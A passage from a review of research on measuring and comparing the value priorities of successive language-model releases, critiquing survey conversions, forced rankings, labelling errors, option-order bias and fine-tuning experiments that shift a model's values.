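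*Value Portrait* (Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models without using the questionnaire format. Each model read replies to everyday queries and rated how similar they were to its own thoughts. The researchers identified which value a reply expressed by correlating 681 people's reactions to the replies with the same people's PVQ scores. They also centred the models' scores, as Schwartz recommends for people, which shows that centring is feasible with models.

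In 2026 Zhang and Han came closer to Schwartz's own procedure. According to a summary by Didenko and colleagues, Zhang and Han gave all 57 items of the SVS to 30 models from ten developers, with the usual nine-point scale, and collected more than 50,000 answers over repeated trials. Six of the models also answered in Chinese. Zhang and Han found that a "persona vector", a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, correlated at 0.67 with contrasts in the SVS scores, which is some evidence that the answers reflect more than the questionnaire's wording. The sample averages three models per developer, so a design like this could also compare releases from the same developer.

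*GYROval* places 20 models on two broad cultural dimensions, rather than on Schwartz's values, by making them choose between two defensible courses of action. The models kept roughly the same order on each dimension when the topic, the language or the model's role changed, even though their scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. This is rank-order stability. Didenko and colleagues say they didn't test profile stability, which would show whether the priorities within a model had been re-ranked.

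### A survey of 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest comparison to include successive releases. It surveyed 23 closed models and 83 whose weights anyone can download. (This Zhang is not the one who worked with Han.) To compare the models with people, it used questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to religion, politics, work and family. About 95,000 people answered the survey's seventh wave, between 2017 and 2022.

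Zhang and colleagues had to convert the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values, because these questions don't come from a Schwartz questionnaire. Five language models labelled each of 242 questions with the values it involved, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority of the models assigned. The researchers then put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. For the question of how important friends are in one's life, "very important" counts as 1, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to all the questions with that label. For a language model, the researchers weighted each possible answer by the probability that the model would give it.

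They also varied the situation that came with each question, combining four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy) at five levels each. With 242 questions, the 625 combinations make about 150,000 queries per model.

The table shows the three highest-scoring values for the GPT and Claude models, and how far each model's ten scores were from the human average.

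| | First | Second | Third | Distance from human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Stimulation | Self-direction | Hedonism | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o | Stimulation | Universalism | Achievement | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | Stimulation | Hedonism | Self-direction | 1.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stimulation | Hedonism | Self-direction | 1.03 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stimulation | Self-direction | Hedonism | 1.07 |
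| GPT-5 | Stimulation | Hedonism | Universalism | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stimulation | Achievement | Conformity | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Achievement | Stimulation | Conformity | 0.61 |
| Average person | Universalism | Power | Conformity | |

At face value, stimulation ranked first in every GPT release, while the values below it changed rank. Universalism was second for GPT-4o, dropped out of the top three with GPT-4.1 and returned in third place with GPT-5. The two Claude models have the same top three values, but with the first two swapped.

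The order alone doesn't show which values were nearly tied. This matters especially for the Claude models, whose answers varied about twice as much across situations as those of any other model in the comparison. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also belong to the same generation, so the swap between them isn't evidence of how Claude's priorities changed over time.

### Why power comes second

The last row of the table is a good check on the conversion. It shows the average person ranking power second, whereas people in nearly every country rank it last in Schwartz's own surveys. It's hard to believe that World Values Survey respondents care so much more about power than Schwartz's respondents, so the conversion probably explains the difference.

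The labels may be part of the problem. All five models labeled the question about friends as involving stimulation and conformity. By Schwartz's definitions, the obvious label is benevolence, concern for the people one is often in contact with. As a result, anyone who says that friends are very important gets the highest score on that question for both stimulation (wanting excitement) and conformity (restraining impulses that might upset others), even though these values are on opposite sides of the circle.

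Zhang and colleagues treat unanimous agreement as a sign of high confidence. But a vote can't remove mistakes that the voters share, and language models often misidentify values. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, 2026) asked models to identify the value expressed in 1,000 short Russian texts that two people had labelled independently. The models' first choice was right for 68 per cent of the texts, and their top three choices included the right value for 89 per cent, so when they were wrong they had often confused similar values. Chetvergov and colleagues warn that such errors can bias a value profile.

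A second problem is that, even if every label were correct, scores from the World Values Survey couldn't be compared across values as PVQ scores can. The PVQ uses the same question for every value, while the World Values Survey uses different kinds of questions for different subjects. Some are easier to agree with than others, and a value will score highly if its questions happen to be easy to agree with.

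This matters most for a value with few questions. Later in the study, Zhang and colleagues try to shift two models' values, and every change they report in power is an amount that two four-option questions would produce, such as 0.165, 0.335 or 0.5. If only two questions measure power, its rank depends heavily on which two they are.

When 14 models answered the PVQ in *STONIC* (2026), self-direction ranked first on average, stimulation sixth and power last. We therefore shouldn't conclude that GPT models value stimulation most.

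Comparing two versions avoids some of these problems. If the questions for stimulation are easy to agree with, they are easy for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so the advantage largely cancels out when we subtract one version's score from the other's. Subtraction doesn't correct wrong labels, so the comparison can detect that two versions answer differently but may attribute the difference to the wrong values. If GPT-5 gave friends more importance than GPT-4.1 did, its score for stimulation would rise, and a reader would think that it had come to care more about novelty.

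Zhang and colleagues sort the human respondents into five types. They describe the largest, 37 per cent of the sample, as high in stimulation and self-direction, but their table lists this type's top three values as power, universalism and conformity.

### Level or priorities?

The distances in the last column of the table compare whole profiles. Zhang and colleagues use raw scores and do not describe centring them, so the distances reflect differences in the overall level of the scores as well as in value priorities.

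GPT-5's scores are a distance of 0.97 from the human average. A model with exactly the same priorities as people would be just as far away if it scored 0.308 higher on each of the ten values, because 0.308 × √10 is about 0.97. Uniformly higher scores can't explain the whole distance, since GPT-5's top three values differ from the average person's, but they could explain most of it. Models that tend to give positive answers would be expected to score high on nearly everything.

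Zhang and colleagues split the gap between models and national groups of people into two parts. They find that about 92 per cent of it comes from a difference in averages and the rest from a difference in how much the answers vary. Each of the ten scores is averaged separately, and an average can go up either because all ten scores rise together or because one value overtakes another. The 92 per cent therefore doesn't measure differences in priorities alone.

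The human types suggest that the overall level of scores matters a good deal in these data. One type, which Zhang and colleagues call "quiet conformists", makes up 24 per cent of respondents and scores low on all ten values. These people may simply avoid the top end of the scale.

A model can also be far from the human average and still rank the same value first. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest from the human average in the main comparison, at 1.51, but its top value was universalism, the same as the average person's. GPT-4o was much closer to the average, but its top value was stimulation. Centred scores for each version would show how much of each distance is a difference in priorities, and researchers could calculate them from answers that Zhang and colleagues already have.

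### One release after another

Zhang and colleagues also trace three model families through successive releases: GPT from GPT-2 to GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen from the first generation to Qwen3, and Meta's Llama from the first generation to Llama 3.2. They report that value profiles differ between successive releases and that later models' answers cluster more tightly. They conclude that a model's version is "essential metadata in any value evaluation".

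For this part they reduced the ten scores to a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar profiles close together. The table gives the distance on that map between the centre of each model's answers and the centre of the human answers. The units have no meaning outside the map.

| Family | Distance from the human centre, in order of release |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o 5.3, GPT-4.1 4.8, GPT-5 3.9, GPT-5.1 6.7, GPT-5.2 4.8 |
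| Qwen, 7 or 8 billion parameters | Qwen 5.4, Qwen1.5 7.1, Qwen2.5 4.1, Qwen3 5.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Qwen 6.1, Qwen1.5 3.1, Qwen2.5 6.4, Qwen3 3.9 |
| Llama, 7 or 8 billion parameters | Llama 2.9, Llama 2 4.0, Llama 3 2.3, Llama 3.1 1.7 |

The releases differ, but not in any consistent direction. The two sizes of Qwen move in opposite directions at every step, so these figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that later and larger Qwen models lie progressively further from people.

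The distances are also a poor measure of re-ranking. UMAP is good at showing which profiles are neighbours but can stretch or shrink larger distances. Two versions can have very different profiles and still be equally far from the human centre, if they lie on different sides of it. And because the map is built from raw scores, its distances reflect both how highly a model rates the values overall and how it ranks them.

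The claim that answers become more tightly clustered in successive models depends on including GPT-2. That model, from 2019, was trained to continue text, not to answer questions, so its answers are probably scattered because it can't do the task. The trend disappears among later models. Zhang and colleagues' measure of spread is 0.10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.08 for GPT-4.1 and 0.15 for GPT-5.

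Model size also complicates comparisons between generations. Among the Qwen models in the main comparison, achievement ranks first and benevolence second in both the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. In both the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, self-direction ranks first, with achievement and stimulation in the next two places. In these top values, a model resembles one of similar size from the next generation more than it resembles a larger or smaller model from its own. Someone who compared the small Qwen2.5 with the larger Qwen3 would find a big change in priorities and might attribute it to the generation rather than to size.

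*Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (2026) found something similar in eight models from three families, although it looked at the structure of values rather than priorities. The relationships between values were more alike among large models from different families than among small models from the same family. Models that share a name can therefore differ, and a fair comparison of releases has to hold size constant, along with the questions, the prompt and the settings.

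Successive versions of a language model can be related in different ways. A company may make a new release by training an existing model further, or it may train a new model from scratch and give it the next version number. When Marta answers a questionnaire at 25 and again at 35, both sets of answers come from the same person. Comparing a model trained from scratch with its predecessor is more like comparing Marta with a younger sister who grew up in the same house.

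Whatever explains the differences, Zhang and colleagues are right to advise recording the model version, because a result for one release of GPT or Qwen may not hold for the next.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version avoids this problem. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers make the tuned version by training the base model further on examples of good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers, until it behaves like an assistant. The comparison therefore follows one model through a change, as a panel study follows the same people over time.

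Zhang and colleagues find that tuning moves the centre of a model's answers, by an amount and in a direction that depend on the model family. The distance from the human centre rose from 1.7 to 7.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but barely changed for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 4.0 to 3.8. They infer that how a developer tunes a model matters, and that more tuning doesn't automatically make a model's values more human.

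Their figures support the second conclusion well, and are less consistent than their description suggests. They write that tuning moves Qwen models almost directly towards the human reference, but of the 18 Qwen pairs they list, nine ended up closer to the human centre after tuning and nine further away. The smallest Qwen3 model's distance from the centre rose from 2.4 to 10.6.

It is less clear that tuning re-ranked any values. Suppose that a base model does not process the prompt as a questionnaire and spreads its probability evenly over the four possible answers to each question. All ten of its scores will be about 0.5, so it has no priorities among the values. Suppose that after tuning it can do the task but leans towards the positive answer every time, so that all ten scores rise to about 0.8. The profile has then moved by 0.95, as far as GPT-4o is from the average person, although no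 value has risen relative to another.

Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to think step by step before answering, which changes the prompt but not the model. In the Qwen family, this changed the distance from the human centre by a median of 1.6, compared with 1.9 for tuning. Both figures measure changes in distance from one fixed point, so they may understate how far a profile moved. A researcher who prompted the base model one way and the tuned model another could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

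### Making models rank

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, avoided the problem of level by using the Q-sort, a technique from psychology, instead of ratings. In a Q-sort, people sort statements into columns from most to least important, and each column holds a fixed number of statements.

Their set contains 140 moral statements, such as "Protecting civil liberties is a core moral task of any just society." The statements go into nine columns scored from +4 to −4, with eight statements in each end column and 28 in the middle one. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements by hand, taking a median of 44 minutes. Each model ranked all 140 statements by priority, and a program divided the ranking into columns of the required sizes.

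A forced ranking suits the question of whether priorities have changed, because a model's tendency to agree with everything doesn't affect the ranking. Every completed sort has a mean of zero, so there is no change in overall level to remove. Every sort also has the same spread, whereas ratings can still differ in spread after centring.

This has a convenient mathematical consequence. The squares of the 140 scores always add up to 640, so if *r* is the Pearson correlation between two sorts:

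squared distance = 1,280 × (1 − *r*)

Unlike with ratings, correlation and distance therefore always give the same answer, and the answer is entirely about priorities.

The sort has the usual drawbacks of a forced ranking. Ordering 140 statements is also a long task, so some differences between two sorts will be mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models, three each from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model did the task ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, for 240 sorts in total. The three Qwen3 models differ in size, but the other families include successive releases. The table shows how closely each model's repeated sorts agreed at temperature 0, and how similar its "value structure" was to the human one, where 1 is a perfect match.

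| Model | Average correlation between repeated sorts | Similarity to human structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.00 | undefined |

Releases in one family differ on both measures, and newer models aren't reliably more similar to people. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's release date is a poor guide to its results.

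The second column of figures is misleading because the researchers worked out structure differently for people and for models. For people, they found three typical ways of sorting the statements and described each statement by its place in all three. For a model, they looked for the main ways in which its ten repeated sorts differed from one another, so its structure came from its inconsistencies. A model that gives the same ranking every time has no structure by this method, which is why the figure for Gemini 3 Flash Preview is undefined. The two smaller Qwen3 models had the same problem at both temperatures.

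In the GPT and DeepSeek families, more consistent versions resembled people less. Similarity to people fell from 0.37 in GPT-5.1 to 0.19 in GPT-5.2, but the newer model may have different priorities or may just give more consistent answers.

The human standard is also open to doubt. The typical sort that best describes 22 of the 35 people puts the statement about civil liberties in the lowest column, which the instructions reserve for the most harmful or morally troubling principles. Few people can have meant that, but someone who has to fill the column with eight statements from a mostly agreeable list will end up rating as harmful or troubling some that they accept.

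A more direct way to compare two versions would be to correlate their average sorts. If GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had the same underlying priorities, the first column of figures implies that a single sort from each would correlate at only about 0.59 (the square root of 0.47 × 0.73). This is low because GPT-5.1 is so inconsistent that a typical statement moves by about two columns between two of its runs. Averaging ten sorts removes most of this noise and raises the expected correlation to about 0.93. A correlation of 0.6 would therefore be strong evidence of a change if it were between averages of ten sorts, but no evidence if it were between single sorts.

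The set of statements limits which changes the sort can detect. Zheng and colleagues gave each statement a main label from Schwartz's 19 narrower values. Forty-two of the 140 statements express concern for equality and justice, only one expresses hedonism, and none expresses stimulation, humility or power over resources. The sort therefore can't test whether GPT models put stimulation first, and it could miss a large change in how a model ranks pleasure or wealth. The instructions also call for ranking the statements by the priority they deserve as general moral principles. This differs slightly from Schwartz's question, since Marta can consider security very important in her own life without thinking of it as a moral principle.

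The most worrying result comes from a small check in which Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1 and ran each wording three times. The average rankings from different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. With three runs per wording, some of the disagreement is noise, but by the same calculation as before, noise alone should have left the correlation at temperature 0 at around 0.7. Rewording the instructions therefore seems to have changed the ranking of a single version more than chance would explain.

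## Does a model have one ranking to change?

If Marta put security first on a written form and independence first in conversation an hour later, we would ask whether she had a settled ranking, rather than say she had changed it. Anyone who claims that a new model version has different priorities from its predecessor has to answer the same question about both versions, because priorities can change between versions only if each version's ranking holds across different ways of asking.

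### Four ways of asking

In August 2026, *STONIC* compared four ways of asking models about their values. It tested 35 configurations, counting the base and instruction-tuned forms of a model separately, on 5,144 situations from four existing collections, ranging from everyday dilemmas to decisions about deploying AI.

For each situation, a model rated prewritten responses one at a time by how similar each was to its own thoughts. It also chose between the responses in pairs, and wrote its own short answer without seeing them. Separately, it filled in the 40-item PVQ.

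For a situation about a divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When the model chose between pairs of responses, a different one won all its pairings. The model's own answer was about seeing a lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources.

Another language model, ValueLlama, then labelled the prewritten responses and the free answers with the Schwartz values they supported or opposed. These labels produced a ranking of the ten values for each format, and the researchers correlated the rankings within each model.

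| Formats compared | Configurations | Median Spearman correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and paired choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Paired choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.44 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| PVQ and free answers | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

For comparison, the typical adult in the Dutch panel had a correlation of 0.70 between rankings twelve years apart. A typical model's values therefore changed order about as much between ratings and choices as a typical Dutch adult's did over twelve years. Both formats also used the same responses with the same labels, which made agreement more likely. If a model always chose the responses it had rated highly, its two rankings would tend to agree no matter how wrong the labels were.

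The PVQ and the free answers hardly correlated at all. The average rankings show where they differ.

| Value | PVQ | Ratings | Paired choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
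| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Self-direction ranks first on the PVQ, while benevolence ranks first in the free answers. Conformity is ninth on the PVQ but first in the isolated ratings, and universalism drops from second on the PVQ to ninth in the free answers. The average PVQ and free-answer rankings correlate at 0.15, but this falls to −0.17 without power, which ranks last in both. Each column averages a different set of models (14 for the PVQ, 34 for the free answers), so a difference of one or two places means little.

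If a researcher gave the PVQ to one version of a model and labelled the values in the next version's free answers, conformity would seem to have a much higher priority in the new version, and universalism a much lower one. Someone who compares figures from two papers can mix methods in this way without meaning to.

### What the formats leave open

The situation largely determines which values a free answer can express. Answers to the dilemmas about AI expressed security most, for example, while answers to the everyday dilemmas expressed conformity and benevolence. This variation doesn't by itself show that models lack stable priorities.

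ValueLlama detected universalism in only 4.5 per cent of free answers, but nearly all of those answers supported it. It detected self-direction in 28 per cent, where support was much more mixed. Universalism may therefore rank ninth because it was seldom relevant to the situations, in which case the ranking doesn't show how a model would weigh it when it was relevant.

ValueLlama also found no value in 47 per cent of the free answers. The researchers had decided in advance that a claim about matching value profiles needed usable data for at least 80 per cent of the items in each of the four collections, and no configuration met that requirement. We therefore can't tell whether a model's ratings and free answers express the same values.

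Fourteen of the 15 base models gave too few usable ratings or choices to compare the two. This rules out a before-and-after test of whether instruction tuning made models' choices more consistent with their ratings.

There is no human comparison either. A person's PVQ ranking might also be quite different from the values a program found in their advice about a stranger's divorce.

### When the labels are wrong

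The free-answer ranking depends on which program does the labelling. In *STONIC*, universalism ranked ninth when ValueLlama labelled the free answers and first when a second program labelled the same extracted passages. The two sets of labels differ mainly on whether universalism is present. The programs also use different criteria, since the second looks for any expression of a value and ValueLlama looks for support or opposition, but this doesn't explain the gap because ValueLlama counted universalism as supported almost every time it found it.

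Three human annotators labelled 200 of the answers as a check. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, ValueLlama scored 0.585 at detecting the values that most of the annotators saw, and the second program scored 0.784. ValueLlama's developers didn't train it simply to detect whether a value is present, and the annotators agreed only moderately. Even so, the near-zero correlation between the PVQ and the free answers may be due as much to the labelling as to the models.

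When Chetvergov and colleagues tested models on Russian texts, about half of the labelling errors were confusions between neighbouring values on the circle, twice as many as expected by chance. Some of these confusions went mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. They also labelled conformity texts as security far more often than the reverse.

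The size of these errors varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence. Granite 3.3 labelled 66 per cent of the stimulation texts as hedonism, while SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71 per cent of the hedonism texts as stimulation.

Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers express universalism and another 20 per cent express benevolence. If Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled them with the error rate above and made no other mistakes, it would label 36 per cent as benevolence and 4 per cent as universalism. If a researcher then switched to a perfect labeller for the next version of the model, that version would seem to have much less concern for friends and family and more for humanity, even if its answers were identical.

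Using one labelling model throughout avoids this problem, but its errors still affect the results. If a new version of the model being tested gave more universalist answers, a typical labeller would mislabel about three in ten of the extra ones as benevolence.

### When a model changes during the study

The labelling model may change even when researchers mean to keep it the same. Many use models hosted on a company's servers, and some model names refer to whichever release is current.

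In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how much a change of version matters when models grade essays. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese essays, and most of them also graded 1,400 English ones. The twelve included five pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same company. In every pair, one model graded more harshly than the other, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model became unavailable before it could grade the English essays.

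Essay grades aren't values, and a labeller that became stricter about all ten values by the same amount would produce only a level change, which centring removes. But centring wouldn't help if the new version became stricter about only one value, such as security. Sunkavalli recommends having the model regrade a fixed set of essays periodically. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five differences, and detecting the smallest took about a hundred. Researchers who study values could do the same with texts that people have already labelled.

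The model under study can also change while its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a possible case with GPT-4o as a judge. In each round, a program picked one of eleven strategies for answering a question, GPT-4o compared the result with a standard answer, and the program then used winning strategies more often. Liu measured how far the program's learned habits carried over from text tasks to visual ones. In May 2026 they carried over strongly in all eight runs. In June, with the same model name and procedure, the effect was exactly zero in all eight.

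Liu infers that the model had received a silent update and calls this the only plausible explanation, but there are others.

The requests went through a third-party service, which may have passed them to a different model or failed to return usable verdicts. Eight results of exactly zero are also odd for a procedure that picks strategies at random. When Liu used another service on 27 June, the effect returned. A fault in the first service seems at least as likely as a silent update to GPT-4o. Either way, someone who compared only May with early June would have reported a large change in the model's behaviour.

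Different names may also refer to the same model. Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, two of the 20 models that Didenko and colleagues tested for the GYROval benchmark, gave identical results on all 214 scenarios for which they produced usable answers.

The simplest safeguard is to test the old and new versions at the same time and check that the old version still answers as it did before. This is easy with models whose weights anyone can download, but impossible with a hosted model that the company has withdrawn.

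### The order of the options

When models choose between two options, they tend to favour one because of its position. *STONIC* presented every pair in both orders, so a model that ignored position would choose the first option exactly half the time. All 18 configurations with enough data departed from this, choosing the first option between 39 and 66 per cent of the time. Ten favoured the first option and eight favoured the second.

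Successive versions of a model can lean towards different option positions. The instruction-tuned Granite 3.3 chose the first option 61 per cent of the time, and Granite 4.1 chose it 44 per cent of the time. If a researcher always listed a secure option before an independent one, and neither version favoured either value, these leanings alone would lower the share of secure choices from 61 to 44 per cent. The newer version would then seem to give independence a higher priority than the older one did.

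Asking a question in both orders reveals whether the order affects the model's answer, but it takes twice as many queries. Repeating the question in the same order doesn't reveal this, and neither does telling the model that the order is random, according to research that Didenko and colleagues review.

Questionnaires have a similar weakness. Didenko and colleagues describe a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with statements expressing a trait tend to disagree with statements expressing its opposite, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. In the models, the correlations were from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed with one kind of statement also tended to agree with the other. Centring removes a tendency to agree equally with every item, but not a tendency to agree that is stronger for some items than for others.

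### Is there a value circle in the answers?

Even if a model's ranking depends on how it is asked, its answers might still follow Schwartz's circle. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, fill in the PVQ 300 times under each of several prompts. They measured how far the resulting maps of values were from the human one, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

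With the plain instructions, the misfit ranged from 0.42 to 0.92. It fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as protecting the environment. The model then gave high scores to that value and its neighbours and low scores to values on the other side of the circle, though the prompt named only that one value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities.

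The missing circle is weak evidence for that conclusion. A map of correlations needs respondents who differ from one another, and 300 runs of one model with one prompt differ mostly by chance. If Marta filled in the PVQ 300 times in one afternoon, her answers probably wouldn't form a circle either. Stronger evidence is that, with the plain prompt, some models gave inconsistent answers to differently worded questions about the same value. The good fit with the other prompt shows that models can predict what else a person with a given value is likely to care about, which doesn't require priorities of their own.

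Kovač and colleagues found that models varied widely in how stable their value priorities were across conversations. They also tested whether the values predicted how models behaved in a donation task. Didenko and colleagues report that the correlations were below 0.3. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their figures are a poor guide to current ones.

Researchers have since looked for the circle inside models. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) identifies two kinds of direction in a model's internal activity that correspond to the ten values, one for when the model expresses a value unprompted and one for when the prompt asks for it. The parts shared by the two kinds of direction formed clusters that matched Schwartz's four broad groups, but the parts that differed did not form a circle.

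*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) also reports that values from the same broad group have similar directions. But security and self-direction, the two values that pull Marta towards different jobs, had similar directions too. A model with this structure may represent both as related subjects without representing the conflict between them.

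A model can even recover much of the structure without answering any questions. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) compared the PVQ items using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The results matched the value dimensions about as well as human answers did, although the method needed refining to reproduce the negative correlations between opposing values. An embedding has no priorities, so the structure must come from how people write about these goals. Two model versions that reproduce the circle have probably both learned this structure from text, but they could still rank the values differently or have no settled ranking.

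### Consistent choices and a stable order of models

Some models, however, do behave consistently. In *STONIC*, the ratings predicted the paired choices in all 17 configurations with enough data, and in ten of them the result passed every check the researchers had set in advance. Those ten chose the response they had rated higher between 67 and 86 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Models also strongly favoured their own earlier answers over the prewritten ones, even when the researchers swapped the order.

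Consistent choices are evidence that a model's answers aren't arbitrary. But a model can prefer the same response twice because it is more practical or more polite, whichever values it expresses. To show stable value priorities, a model would have to favour one value over another, such as security over independence, across many situations in which the responses differed in other ways.

Another reassuring result is that the models in Didenko and colleagues' benchmark kept roughly the same order relative to one another while their scores shifted. The order changed least when the researchers varied the temperature and most when they varied the model's role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both of the benchmark's cultural dimensions, but T-lite moved from 19th to 4th on one of them.

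But models can stay in the same order relative to one another while each model's own priorities change, just as Marta and Jonas could both move self-direction to first place without changing places with each other. On average, the models chose the more independent-minded or secular option 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57 per cent of the time when acting as an agent. A shift that large could easily move independence below another value within a model, even if the models stayed in the same order.

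The way the benchmark presents its options could also make the order look more stable than it is. Didenko and colleagues always listed the two options in the same order, and the independent-minded or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that favoured second options would therefore get a higher score in every role and on every topic. They report that a pilot study found no substantial order effects, but they no longer have the details.

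Some models' scores are also more consistent across roles than others'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 varied by no more than 0.12 between roles, while A-vibe's varied by 0.39 on one dimension and 0.50 on the other. It may therefore make sense to speak of priorities for some models but not others. If a consistent version replaces an erratic one, the new version may have a settled ranking where the old one had none, and it would be misleading to say that the model's priorities had changed.

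## Experiments that change a model's priorities by training

A new version of a model may differ from the previous one in its training data, training method and size. If the new version rates security higher, outsiders can't tell which change was responsible, or whether the model would now give different advice. Researchers can address both questions by training one copy of a model to rate a value differently, training a second copy without that difference, and comparing what the two copies do.

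### Training on survey answers

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, used training to change the value priorities of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They assembled 594 statements, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values. To get a baseline, they had each model rate the statements from 1 to 6, for instance by how strongly a statement motivated its actions.

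For each value, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the same questions. They set every answer about the target value to 1 and kept every other answer at the baseline. They trained a control copy the same way, but with all answers at the baseline. The training data consisted only of survey questions and numbers, so it contained no arguments against security or examples of reckless behavior.

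On statements left out of the training, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.3 points in Falcon, 2.4 in Llama and 2.6 in Qwen. Ratings of the other values moved by only 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points, up or down. The models' priorities therefore changed a lot, while the overall level of their ratings hardly changed. Hedonism, which had the fewest test questions, was the main exception. Its rating didn't move in Falcon and fell by only 0.3 points in Qwen and 0.6 in Llama.

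### From ratings to verdicts

To test whether the training affected more than survey answers, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who recently got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdicts expected from someone who cares a lot about that value and someone who cares little. In the loan case, a person who cares a lot about the value should side with the writer, and one who cares little should side with the friend. Two people checked 290 of the labels and mostly found them reasonable.

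The researchers then measured how far each trained copy moved towards the "cares little" verdict, compared with the control copy. A model that moved all its probability from one verdict to the opposite one would score 200. The table shows this score beside the fall in the survey rating for the seven values with enough posts.

| Value trained down | Falcon: rating fell by | Falcon: verdict shift | Llama: rating fell by | Llama: verdict shift | Qwen: rating fell by | Qwen: verdict shift |
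|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 3.0 | 13.7 | 3.3 | 19.2 | 2.6 | 39.6 |
| Benevolence | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| Conformity | 2.3 | −3.6 | 1.9 | −2.4 | 3.1 | −3.0 |
| Power | 1.5 | −0.9 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Security | 2.8 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 60.7 |
| Self-direction | 1.8 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 25.6 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Universalism | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 14.6 |

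For five of the seven values, verdicts moved in the expected direction in all three models. This is good evidence that the effect can spread beyond the survey, because the training never mentioned disputes or verdicts.

But the effect was mostly small. The average shifts were 5 for Falcon, 11 for Llama and 19 for Qwen, equivalent to moving about 3, 5 and 9 percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite. Security alone accounts for more than half of Qwen's average, which would be 9.5 without it.

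How far a model's rating of a value falls is also a poor predictor of how far its verdicts shift. Across the seven values, the correlation between the two is about 0.3 in Falcon, 0.4 in Llama and zero in Qwen, though seven values are too few for a precise estimate. For example, Qwen's rating of conformity fell by 3.1 points, slightly more than its rating of security did, but its verdicts on posts about conformity moved a little in the wrong direction.

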